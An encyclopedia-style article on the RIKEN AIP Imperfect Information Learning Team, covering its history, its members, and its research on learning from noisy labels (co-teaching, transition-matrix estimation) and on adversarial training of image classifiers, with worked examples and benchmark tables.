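# RIKEN AIP research on learning with noisy labels and robust machine learning

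## RIKEN AIP and the problem of wrong training labels

The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) is a Japanese national research centre for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its Imperfect Information Learning Team works on the problem that these examples are often bad. Annotators mislabel images, attackers tamper with inputs, and the data that a company collects this year may not resemble the data its system receives next year. The team first worked mostly on image classifiers and has since moved towards the human judgements that developers use to align language models.

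### The centre since 2016

RIKEN began in 1917 as a private foundation for physics and chemistry and is now a national research institute with sites across Japan. It opened AIP in April 2016 under a project of the education and science ministry, MEXT (RIKEN AIP, 2025). The centre had three research groups, covering general-purpose methods, applications such as medicine and disaster prevention, and the place of AI in society. Japan had little presence in machine learning at the time. In a ten-year review for a ministry committee, *理研AIPセンター 10年の振り返りと今後の方向性*, Sugiyama (2026) counted eight papers from the whole country at the 2015 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. AIP alone had 46 papers there in 2025.

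The ministry's project ended in March 2026, at the end of the Japanese fiscal year. That month the centre closed its AI in Society group and eight teams, according to RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page. It now has three groups: Mathematical Intelligence (the theory and reliability of machine learning), Domain Intelligence (AI for particular sciences) and Physical Intelligence (robots and other systems that act in the world). The Imperfect Information Learning Team belongs to the Mathematical Intelligence Group, which is responsible for the reliability, interpretability and safety of AI (RIKEN AIP, 2026). The same group has a small unit for privacy and fairness.

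The centre's half-yearly activity report stopped too. RIKEN AIP's *About AIP* page labels the issue for July 2025 to March 2026 "Final issue", but neither the page nor the issue itself, RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2026), gives a reason. Its coverage stops in the month when the ministry's project ended, so the report most likely ended with the project, though this is an inference from the dates. The centre continued after the project, as its director had announced in the July 2025 pamphlet, and RIKEN AIP's *News List (2026)* (2026) lists activity into November, including 81 papers accepted at that year's NeurIPS.

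The mandate has changed mostly in emphasis, with more AI for science, more robotics, and no separate group for law and ethics. According to Sugiyama's review, the centre plans to apply its work on weak labels and robustness to the post-training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Post-training is the stage at which developers adapt a model that has already learned from a huge body of data.

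### Sugiyama, Niu and Han

Masashi Sugiyama has directed AIP since 2016 and also leads the team. He taught at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from 2001 and has been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014, according to RIKEN AIP's *Masashi Sugiyama (Ph.D.)* page.

Gang Niu completed his doctorate under Sugiyama in 2013, worked as a software engineer at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and then followed Sugiyama to the University of Tokyo as an assistant professor. According to his home page, *Gang Niu (Senior Research Scientist at RIKEN)*, he joined AIP as a visitor in 2017, took a permanent post there in October 2020, and became a senior research scientist in April 2023. He has co-authored much of the team's work on wrong labels.

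It is a little unclear whether Niu is still there. The team's June 2026 member list on AIP's site omits him, but RIKEN's undated *Imperfect Information Learning Team* page still lists him as a senior research scientist. So does a March 2026 team poster by RIKEN AIP (2026), and a list of accepted conference papers from RIKEN AIP (2026) gave the centre as his affiliation in May. Neither member list mentions a departure, and his absence from one of them is weak evidence that he has left.

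Bo Han came to the subject through crowdsourcing, the practice of collecting labels from many people online. As a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, he spent two years having papers rejected by the leading conferences, he recalled in IEEE Computer Society's *Computing's Top 30* (2026). He then interned at AIP and published the co-teaching paper in 2018. Hong Kong Baptist University's *People Listing* dates the internship to 2018–19 and a postdoctoral post under Sugiyama to 2019–20. Han is now an associate professor at that university, where he built a research group on trustworthy machine learning. He kept his connection to AIP as a visiting scientist, a title he still used in the May 2026 interview, although the June member list omits him as well. Much of the research associated with AIP therefore comes from a network that includes students and co-authors in Hong Kong,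 Sydney and elsewhere. Sugiyama, Niu and Han also wrote a textbook, *Machine Learning with Noisy Labels*, with Tongliang Liu and Nan Lu.

### What can be wrong with training data

In a 2023 talk on the team's research, *Machine Learning from Weak, Noisy, and Biased Supervision*, the director, Sugiyama, sorted the threats to a learning system into insufficient information, label noise and biased data. Insufficient information is the mildest, since the data need not contain anything false. For example, a click on an advertisement shows that the user liked it, but a user who doesn't click may dislike it or just lack time. Learning from such partial evidence is called weakly supervised learning, and it was an early speciality of the team.

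In *RIKEN Collaborative Research Fund*, Han uses a different division, based on which part of the data is at fault, and lists noisy labels alongside adversarial examples and data from outside the training distribution. A noisy label is a training label that differs from the true one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The categories overlap. Sugiyama pointed out that label noise is itself a kind of distribution shift, because inputs and labels are paired differently in the training data than in the world.

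Noisy labels come from human error and faulty sensors. An annotator may be careless or unable to tell two breeds of dog apart, and some photographs are too blurred for anyone to judge. In regression, where a model predicts a number, random errors cancel out given enough data. If a thermometer reads randomly too high or too low, the model still converges on the right curve. Sugiyama stressed that classification does not work this way. Flipping a label replaces one category with another, and the errors do not average to zero. A model that fits the flipped labels perfectly has learned how often annotators write "cat" rather than how often the animal is a cat.

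How much damage follows depends on where the wrong labels go. The fraction of training labels that are wrong is the noise rate, ε. Researchers commonly take a clean dataset and corrupt it at a known rate, in one of two patterns:

- Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. With ten classes and ε = 50%, a cat keeps its correct label half the time and receives each of the nine wrong ones about 5.6% of the time. The truth still outnumbers every rival by nine to one.
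- Pair noise sends all the wrong labels to one similar class. At ε = 45%, 55 cats in a hundred carry the label "cat" and 45 carry the label "lynx". The noise rate is lower than in the symmetric example, but the margin has nearly gone, and above 50% the wrong label would be in the majority.

Both patterns give every cat image the same chance of being mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error varies with the individual example, so an ambiguous image gets a wrong label more often than a clear one. This is closer to how people make mistakes. Sugiyama gave the example of data near the boundary between two classes, where errors are concentrated. Instance-dependent noise is also much harder to handle, and a method that does well on artificially flipped labels may not do well on labels from real annotators.

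### Why networks fit wrong labels

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Modern networks have enough weights to fit almost any training set. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by replacing the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly, even though there was no pattern to find. So a network that trains for long enough on noisy labels will also reproduce the errors, and a low training loss doesn't show that it has learned the right thing.

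Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones, a tendency called the memorization effect, which Devansh Arpit and colleagues studied in the same year. The usual explanation is that thousands of correctly labelled cats all push the weights in roughly the same direction, while a cat labelled "truck" and a cat labelled "ship" push them in different directions and have to be learned one at a time. Early in training, the loss on each example therefore gives some indication of whether its label is right.

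Sugiyama reported that naive early stopping, which aims to end training at that point, does not work well. This is presumably partly because unusual but correctly labelled examples are also slow to learn, so there is no clean point at which to stop. The explanation also suggests that the effect should be weaker under pair noise, where the wrong labels are consistent enough to form their own pattern.

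According to Sugiyama, older remedies also have limits. Removing suspicious examples before training requires finding outliers without supervision, which is harder than the classification it is meant to help. Loss functions that give less weight to large errors work well in regression but help less in classification. Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, reduces overfitting, but when the noise is strong it makes the model too smooth to follow the real boundary between classes.

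### The transition matrix and forward correction

A more direct approach is to model the errors. The transition matrix Q is a table whose entry in row i, column j is the probability that true class i is recorded as class j. Each row sums to 1. Under symmetric noise with k classes, the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and all the others are ε/(k − 1). For three classes with 45% pair noise, where annotators record cats as lynxes, lynxes as leopards and leopards as cats, Q looks like this:

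| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as lynx | Recorded as leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Lynx | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Leopard | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |

Forward correction, which Giorgio Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses this table to put the network's prediction through the same corruption that the labels went through. The network outputs a vector p of probabilities for the true class. The method multiplies p by Q to get q, the probabilities of the *recorded* label, and compares q with the noisy label. Suppose the network looks at a photograph and predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), meaning that it is 80% confident of a cat. Then

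- recorded as cat: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485
- recorded as lynx: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.415
- recorded as leopard: 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.100

Now suppose the photograph shows a cat but is wrongly labelled "lynx". The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Without correction, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, which is large and pushes the network away from its correct answer. With correction, it is −ln 0.415, or about 0.88, and its gradient instead makes the network slightly *more* confident of a cat, because under this Q a lynx label is quite likely for a cat and impossible for a leopard.

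The correction also changes which prediction minimizes the training loss. Over many clear photographs of cats, 55% of the labels will be "cat" and 45% "lynx". An uncorrected network minimizes its loss by predicting (0.55, 0.45, 0), while a corrected network does so when q equals (0.55, 0.45, 0), which happens only if p is (1, 0, 0), the correct prediction. After training, the user discards Q and takes p as the prediction.

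Another method corrects the loss instead of the prediction, by multiplying the vector of losses for the possible labels by the inverse of Q. Sugiyama presented this as the other main use of the matrix. In the example above, the corrected loss is about −0.14 for the label "cat" and 0.67 for "lynx". Weighted by 0.55 and 0.45, these average to 0.22, exactly the loss the network would have had on a clean "cat" label. The correction is right on average, but a negative loss on a single example is a problem because a flexible network can keep lowering it by becoming more and more confident.

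These methods require knowing Q, which in practice does not come with the data. Sugiyama noted that one cannot in general recover it from noisy labels alone. In the cat example, a recorded split of 55 to 45 could come from clear photographs with 45% pair noise or from truly ambiguous photographs, 55% of them cats, with no noise. Telling the two cases apart requires a further assumption, and researchers have found fairly mild ones that are enough when the noise is the same for every example in a class. Under instance-dependent noise, Q is a function of the input, and Sugiyama called estimating that function "extremely challenging". Co-teaching, in which two networks pick likely-correct examples for each other, does not estimate Q and relies on the memorization effect instead.

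## Training on wrong labels: co-teaching and noise models, 2018 to 2021

Han, Yao and colleagues presented *Co-teaching* at NeurIPS in 2018, a method that uses the memorization effect to pick out wrong labels during training. It needs an estimate of the noise rate, but no clean labels. Over the next three years, AIP researchers and their co-authors tried to improve this kind of selection and to find better ways to estimate the transition matrix.

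### How co-teaching works

The method trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Training goes through the data in small batches, and one pass over the whole dataset is an epoch. For each batch:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the fraction R(T) of examples on which its loss is smallest, where T is the epoch number. This is small-loss selection.
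3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the *other* network selected.

The fraction shrinks over the first ten epochs and then stays constant:

R(T) = 1 − ε · min(T/10, 1)

With a batch of 128 examples and a noise rate of 45%, each network selects about 99 examples at epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards. The networks can safely train on nearly everything early on because they have not started to memorize wrong labels. From epoch 10, the fraction dropped equals the noise rate, so a perfect ranking would remove exactly the mislabeled examples.

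The exchange in step 3 is meant to slow the build-up of errors. The paper compares co-teaching with a version of MentorNet (Lu Jiang and colleagues, 2018) in which a single network selects its own training examples. Suppose that network gives a small loss to a cat labelled "lynx". It trains on the example, which makes the loss smaller still, so it will probably select the example again. In co-teaching, the example goes to a second network, which started from different weights and may well have a large loss on it. Training on it once does limited harm, and the second network is unlikely to select it for the first, so the error persists mainly when both networks make it.

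Decoupling, a 2017 method by Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, also trains two networks, but updates them on the examples where their predictions differ, regardless of the size of the loss. Wrong labels are common among those examples too, so the method has no real way to avoid them.

### The 2018 experiments

Han and colleagues corrupted the training labels of three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). They trained a nine-layer network for 200 epochs, repeated each run five times, and averaged its accuracy on correctly labelled test images over the last ten epochs.

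| Dataset and noise | Standard training | Forward correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.52% | 0.24% | 58.03% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 66.05% | 79.61% | 81.15% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 94.05% | 98.80% | 95.70% | 96.70% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.50% | 6.61% | 48.80% | 58.14% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.87% | 59.83% | 51.49% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
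| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.25% | 84.55% | 80.44% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 31.99% | 1.60% | 26.05% | 31.60% | 34.81% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.21% | 41.04% | 25.80% | 39.00% | 41.37% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.55% | 61.87% | 44.52% | 52.13% | 54.23% |

Co-teaching did best under heavy noise, and its lead was largest on CIFAR-10 with pair noise. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, it beat standard training by less than three percentage points. With 20% symmetric noise, forward correction did best on all three datasets.

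Forward correction scored 6.61% under pair noise, worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The method had to estimate the transition matrix from a network trained on the noisy labels. At 45% pair noise, a modest estimation error can make the wrong class look like the most likely label, and the correction then presumably pushed predictions systematically towards the wrong class.

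Han and colleagues also measured how many of the selected labels were correct. On MNIST with symmetric noise, co-teaching and MentorNet selected correct labels at about the same rate, but co-teaching was more accurate on the test images, so cleaner selection cannot fully explain its advantage. They attributed the advantage to the two networks' different abilities but did not test this separately.

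### When the noise rate is wrong

These experiments used the true value of ε. To test how much this mattered, the paper varied the final drop rate on MNIST. With 45% pair noise, accuracy was 77.86% at a drop rate of 0.75ε, 87.63% at ε, 97.89% at 1.25ε and 69.47% at 1.5ε.

The default was therefore ten points below the best setting, probably because the ranking is imperfect, so a cut at exactly ε lets some wrong labels through and a stricter cut removes most of them. At 1.5 times ε, each network trains on only about 42 of the 128 examples, which the paper suggests may be too few. The pattern was the same with 50% symmetric noise, but with 20% symmetric noise, accuracy was still rising at 1.5 times ε. No single margin is safe in every case, and a user without clean test labels could not easily find the best one.

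The shape of the schedule mattered less. Of nine variants under pair noise, eight scored between 87% and 89%, and one fell to 75.56%.

### Why small losses can indicate correct labels

Han and colleagues left the theory to future work. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) worked out a condition under which small-loss selection succeeds. They assumed that every image has one definite true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class.

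Without correction, a network minimizes its loss on photographs of cats by predicting the cat row of Q. Under 45% pair noise, an image labelled "lynx" then has a loss of −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, if it shows a lynx, and −ln 0.45, or about 0.80, if it shows a cat. The correct label's loss is only slightly smaller. Under 50% symmetric noise with ten classes, the two losses are much further apart, at 0.69 and 2.89.

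The general condition is that each diagonal entry of Q is larger than every other entry in its row and its column. The row part ensures that the network's top prediction is right, and the column part ensures that correct labels have smaller losses than wrong ones. A network trained on finite data only approximates the ideal one, but the losses stay in the same order if its probabilities are off by less than half the gap between the two entries of Q. That allows an error of 0.05 under 45% pair noise and 0.22 under 50% symmetric noise, which largely explains why pair noise is harder even at a lower rate. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Gui and colleagues found that wrong labels could have smaller losses than correct ones once pair noise reached 50%.

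The theorem applies only to comparisons between examples with the same recorded label, whereas co-teaching ranks the whole batch together. If annotators confuse only some of the classes, losses in different classes are not comparable. Gui and colleagues therefore ranked examples within each class and averaged each example's loss over all epochs. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise in some classes and none in others, 94.96% of the examples they selected had correct labels, compared with 90.58% under co-teaching. The theorem covers a single network, so the benefit of exchanging examples between two networks is still supported only by intuition and experiment.

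### Co-teaching+ and SIGUA

Co-teaching assumes that its two networks make different mistakes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the networks' predictions grow more alike during training, until co-teaching behaves much like a single network choosing its own examples. Their method, Co-teaching+, first discards the examples on which the two networks predict the same class. Each network then selects small-loss examples from the rest and passes them to the other. This combines Decoupling's use of disagreement with co-teaching's selection of small-loss examples.

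On the harder, 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, Co-teaching+ averaged 41.19% accuracy under 50% symmetric noise, compared with 37.09% for co-teaching. Under 45% pair noise, co-teaching was slightly ahead, at 27.41% against 26.54%. When Gui and colleagues ran both methods and compared their best epochs, Co-teaching+ was ahead in 11 of 13 settings on CIFAR-10 but behind in all eight on CIFAR-100, where Yu and colleagues had reported an advantage for it. In the same tests, JoCoR, a 2020 method that encourages the two networks to agree, beat both on CIFAR-100. These results don't clearly show that disagreement is what makes two networks useful.

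Selection also does not undo what a network has already learned from a wrong label. *SIGUA* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2020) added a way to unlearn it. The method trains as usual on the selected examples, but for some of the others it takes a much smaller step in the direction that increases the loss, usually with 1% of the normal weight.

An earlier preprint, *Pumpout* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2018), reversed the update on every unselected example. The final method reverses it only for examples whose loss is just above the selection cut-off. If an example's loss is very large, the network has not memorized its label, so there is little to unlearn. An example with a moderate loss is also likely to be mislabelled, but the network has partly memorized its label and might soon select it.

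Han and colleagues illustrated the idea on MNIST with 80% symmetric noise, using the true labels to show the algorithm which training labels were wrong. After 150 epochs a deep network had memorized all the training labels, and its test accuracy was 23%. Ignoring the wrong labels from then on raised accuracy to 41%, while weakly unlearning them raised it to 95%. In practice the wrong labels aren't known in advance, and the gains were smaller. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 images were replaced with unrelated photographs of house numbers, SIGUA raised the accuracy of single-network selection from 79.72% to 81.31%.

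SIGUA can also be added to the correction that multiplies the losses by the inverse of Q. On MNIST with 45% pair noise, this version reached 99.47% when given the true matrix, while the version that selects examples by loss reached 89.37% when given only the noise rate. An accurate matrix, if one could be obtained, would therefore improve results considerably.

### Estimating the transition matrix

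Estimating Q usually starts with an anchor point, an example that almost certainly belongs to one class. If a photograph definitely shows a cat, the probabilities of its possible recorded labels are exactly the cat row of Q. In practice, researchers train a network on the noisy labels, find the image with the highest predicted probability of the label "cat", and use the network's output for that image as the cat row.

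This fails if no image is clear enough. Suppose the best available photograph is 90% likely to show a cat and 10% likely to show a lynx. With 45% pair noise, its recorded label is "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and "lynx" with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.46. The true values in this row of the transition matrix are 0.55 and 0.45, so the estimate reduces the margin between them from 0.10 to 0.035.

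*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), by researchers at Sydney, RIKEN and other institutions, treats the matrix from this procedure as a first guess. Its method, T-Revision, adds an adjustable correction to every entry and learns the corrections together with the classifier. It uses importance weighting, multiplying each example's loss by the predicted probability that its label is the true class, divided by the predicted probability that annotators would record that label. In the earlier example, where the network considers a photograph 80% likely to show a cat, the label "cat" gets a weight of 0.8/0.485, or about 1.65, and "lynx" gets 0.1/0.415, or about 0.24. If Q is right, the average weighted loss approaches the loss on clean labels as the data grows, so reducing it should also improve the matrix.

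To test T-Revision without anchor points, the researchers removed the clearest fifth of the images in each CIFAR-10 class. Under 50% symmetric noise, forward correction's accuracy dropped from 77.92% to 74.32%, and T-Revision's from 83.40% to 81.55%. Co-teaching scored 72.80% on the full dataset, lower than forward correction, whereas it had scored higher in 2018. The 2019 experiments used a different network and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which may account for the change.

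Even a perfect anchor point is not enough if the network's probabilities are poor, and they often are, since the network has been fitting random errors. *Dual T* (2020), from much the same group of institutions, replaces part of the probability estimate with counting. Suppose an overconfident network gives a certain cat a 95% chance of the label "cat" and 5% of "lynx". The method looks at all the images for which "cat" is the network's top prediction, and counts their recorded labels. If 58% are "cat" and 42% "lynx", and the images predicted as "lynx" split in the same way between "lynx" and "leopard", the estimate for the cat row becomes

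- cat: 0.95 × 0.58 = 0.551
- lynx: 0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.428
- leopard: 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021

which is close to the true 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The calculation assumes that once we know the network's prediction, the true class tells us nothing more about the recorded label. This is only approximately true. Counting also needs enough images per class, and on small samples of CIFAR-100 the new estimator could do worse than the old one.

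The paper also tests co-teaching when the noise rate is unknown, using a rate taken from the estimated matrix. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, co-teaching scored 33.96% with the older estimator, compared with 46.47% for standard training. With the dual-T estimator it reached 76.51%. Forward correction gained only about one point from the same change. Co-teaching needs only the noise rate, not the full matrix, but a poor estimate of that rate can make it less accurate than standard training.

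Both papers also used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. In the 2019 paper, co-teaching reached 58.68% and T-Revision 74.18%, although T-Revision had 50,000 clean labels to help initialize its matrix. In *Dual T*, where no method had clean labels, standard training scored 69.03%, T-Revision 71.49%, and co-teaching 64.54% even with the better estimator. These results are probably the most serious evidence against co-teaching as a practical tool, and they come from researchers close to the original work.

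### Errors that depend on the image

One possible reason for the poor result is that real errors are instance-dependent. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, showed how such errors bias small-loss selection. They generated points in three concentric rings and made labels increasingly unreliable towards the top of the plot, with 40% wrong on average. After ten epochs, the method was selecting mostly points from the bottom. The selected labels were cleaner, but the selection had created a distribution shift, because the network was no longer learning from the upper region, where it would also have to make predictions.

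Their remedy requires each label to come with a confidence score, the probability that the label is correct. An automatic labelling system may already produce such a score. The method uses it to estimate the diagonal entry of Q for that image, and refines the estimate during training by comparing a network trained on the noisy labels with the corrected classifier. For classes other than the recorded one, it uses an average.

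The method fills in the rest of each row by assuming that the image affects how often annotators go wrong but not which wrong class they choose. If the diagonal entry for a blurred cat is 0.6, and annotators mistake cats for lynxes three times as often as for leopards, the row is 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for leopard. The method then applies forward correction with a separate matrix for every image. The model is plausible for a photograph in which a distinguishing feature is hidden. But the method still needs anchor points, and scores from an overconfident labelling system would give a misleading matrix.

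### Outside tests and later methods

Gui and colleagues at Nanjing University also compared co-teaching with a simple alternative, which is to stop standard training when accuracy on 5,000 held-out images peaks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise, standard training peaked at 83.20% and fell to 56.12% by the last epoch, while co-teaching peaked at 78.18% and ended at 71.76%. Co-teaching is much safer when training runs to the last epoch, but standard training had the higher peak in 10 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings.

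On CIFAR-100, co-teaching had the higher peak accuracy in seven of eight settings. On a subset of WebVision, a collection of images labeled through web searches, it beat standard training by 63.58% to 58.24%. These results support Sugiyama's view that naive early stopping works poorly more strongly on the harder datasets than on CIFAR-10. Early stopping also requires held-out labels good enough to locate the peak.

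Scores for the same method vary a lot between papers. On CIFAR-10 with nominally 50% symmetric noise, co-teaching reached 74.02% accuracy in 2018, 72.80% in the T-Revision experiments and 85.14% in the experiments of Gui and colleagues, who defined the noise in a way that left only about 45% of the labels wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that the randomness of artificial labels has often led to conflicting comparisons. It introduces CIFAR-N, a version of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, so that researchers can compare methods on the same human mistakes. It also provides a statistical test for whether label errors depend on the image, which researchers can use to check how realistic their artificial noise is.

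The more important change in method was to keep the rejected images. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) separates the training set into probably clean and probably mislabelled examples by fitting a mixture of two distributions to the losses. It then replaces the labels of the suspect images with labels based on the networks' predictions. This is semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. As in co-teaching, there are two networks, and each trains on the division that the other produced.

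Results from Gui and colleagues suggest how much the rejected images can help training. They added MixMatch, the semi-supervised technique that DivideMix builds on, to their own selection method, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a nominal noise rate of 70% rose from 82.21% to 91.51%.

*Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, a 2024 survey, presents this family of methods as a response to the shortcomings of sample selection. It notes that DivideMix still suffers from confirmation bias, in which a network's mistaken predictions become its training labels. Li and colleagues had adopted the exchange between two networks specifically to prevent this. The survey adds that a later method, Robust LR, tries to reduce the bias by estimating how reliable each new label is.

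## Adversarial attacks and distribution shift, 2018 to 2022

A network trained on correctly labeled data can still fail if someone tampers with its inputs or if the data it is used on differs from its training data. AIP researchers and their co-authors tackled both problems much as they had tackled noisy labels, by changing which examples a network trains on and how much each one counts.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

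When an attacker alters an image to make an adversarial example, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount r, often 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the most harmful change to each training image within that limit and trains on the result:

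min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ within r of xᵢ of ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. The attacker chooses x′ to raise the loss, and training adjusts θ to lower it.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD):

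1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than r from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, typically 10 during training.

With r = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 may go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay at 108 while the gradient pushes it upwards. Each step needs another pass through the network, so this kind of training is slow. It also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images.

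### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, attributed the lost accuracy to attacks that push images too far past the decision boundary. If a picture of a cat crosses the boundary into "dog" at step 4, six more steps may move the network's representation of it into the middle of those of real dogs. The network must then learn to label the same region both "cat" and "dog".

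Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack soon after the network makes a mistake. A setting τ, usually between 0 and 3, limits how many more steps the attack may take after that. If the network never makes a mistake, the attack runs for all 10 steps. Most attacks therefore end quickly early in training and take longer as the network becomes harder to fool. Stopping early also saves computation.

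On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported 89.34% accuracy on clean images and 46.13% under a 20-step attack. They compared these results with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard adversarial training, figures taken from an earlier paper. Doubling the pixel limit during training gave 87.00% and 49.86%, so the method could be used to improve robustness instead of clean accuracy. They concluded that robustness need not come at the expense of clean accuracy.

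How well friendly adversarial training preserves robustness depends on when training stops and how strong the attack is. Adversarially trained networks often reach their best robustness partway through training and then lose some of it. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared networks both at their best points and at the end of training. Under a stronger attack, with 40 steps from each of five random starting points, friendly training scored 46.14% at its best point and standard adversarial training scored 51.28%. The two were nearly level at the end of training. Friendly training improves clean accuracy by about two points, but it can reduce robustness somewhat.

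### Giving more weight to vulnerable images

The same paper introduced geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT. A network large enough to memorize every clean image still cannot fit all the attacked versions within 100 epochs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that it should therefore spend its limited capacity on images near the boundary between classes, which are the easiest to attack. They estimated the distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps an image withstands before the network misclassifies it, out of a maximum K. The weight of the image is

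w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

where λ controls how strongly the weights differ. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that withstands three steps gets a weight of 0.982, and one that withstands seven gets 0.018, about 55 times less. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. All images count equally for the first part of training, while the network's boundaries are still poor.

GAIRAT's weighting is nearly the reverse of small-loss selection. The network's prediction for a wrongly labelled image usually disagrees with the label even without an attack, so κ = 0 and the image gets the largest weight. GAIRAT therefore needs clean labels.

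At its best point in training, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training, and lost only about one percentage point on clean images. The improvement did not hold under other attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's logits by 10 while computing the attack. Logits are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, and multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change which class ranks first. GAIRAT's accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. Standard adversarial training was more robust, with a lowest accuracy of 46.73% under the original attack, because scaling the logits made the attack weaker against it.

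Hitaj and colleagues attributed the misleading first result to gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. The original evaluation had used up to 200 PGD steps per image, but more steps don't help much if they follow the same poor directions. A likely explanation is that the attack pushed toward many wrong classes at once. PGD increases each wrong class's score in proportion to its predicted probability, and GAIRAT gives most images little weight, so its training does little to make predictions confident. Multiplying the logits by 10 turns a fivefold difference in probability between two wrong classes into a nearly ten-million-fold one, so the attack concentrates on the most probable wrong class.

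Results from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, fit this explanation. The paper, which Niu, Han and Sugiyama co-authored, tested GAIRAT with the CW attack, which directly compares the correct class with its strongest rival, and with AutoAttack, a set of several strong attacks. An image counts as correct under AutoAttack only if the network withstands all of them. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a large network:

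| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.70% | 48.79% | 52.39% | 47.48% |
| GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 56.18% | 53.40% |
| MAIL with standard adversarial training | 84.83% | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
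| MAIL with TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 56.20% | 53.90% |

TRADES, a 2019 method, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between the clean and attacked versions. Wang and colleagues, who introduced MAIL, argued that the number of steps an attack needs is a poor measure of an image's vulnerability, because it takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack follows. The network still classified one image correctly after 50 ordinary PGD steps, but misclassified it at step 15 when the attack used momentum.

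MAIL instead uses the probabilistic margin, which is the predicted probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class. If the network gives an attacked image of a cat 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", the margin is 0.2. If the figures are reversed, it is −0.2. Images with smaller margins get larger weights. In the version that builds on TRADES, an image with a margin of −0.2 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.2, and no image can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. Under GAIRAT's formula with λ = 0, the largest ratio is about 22,000.

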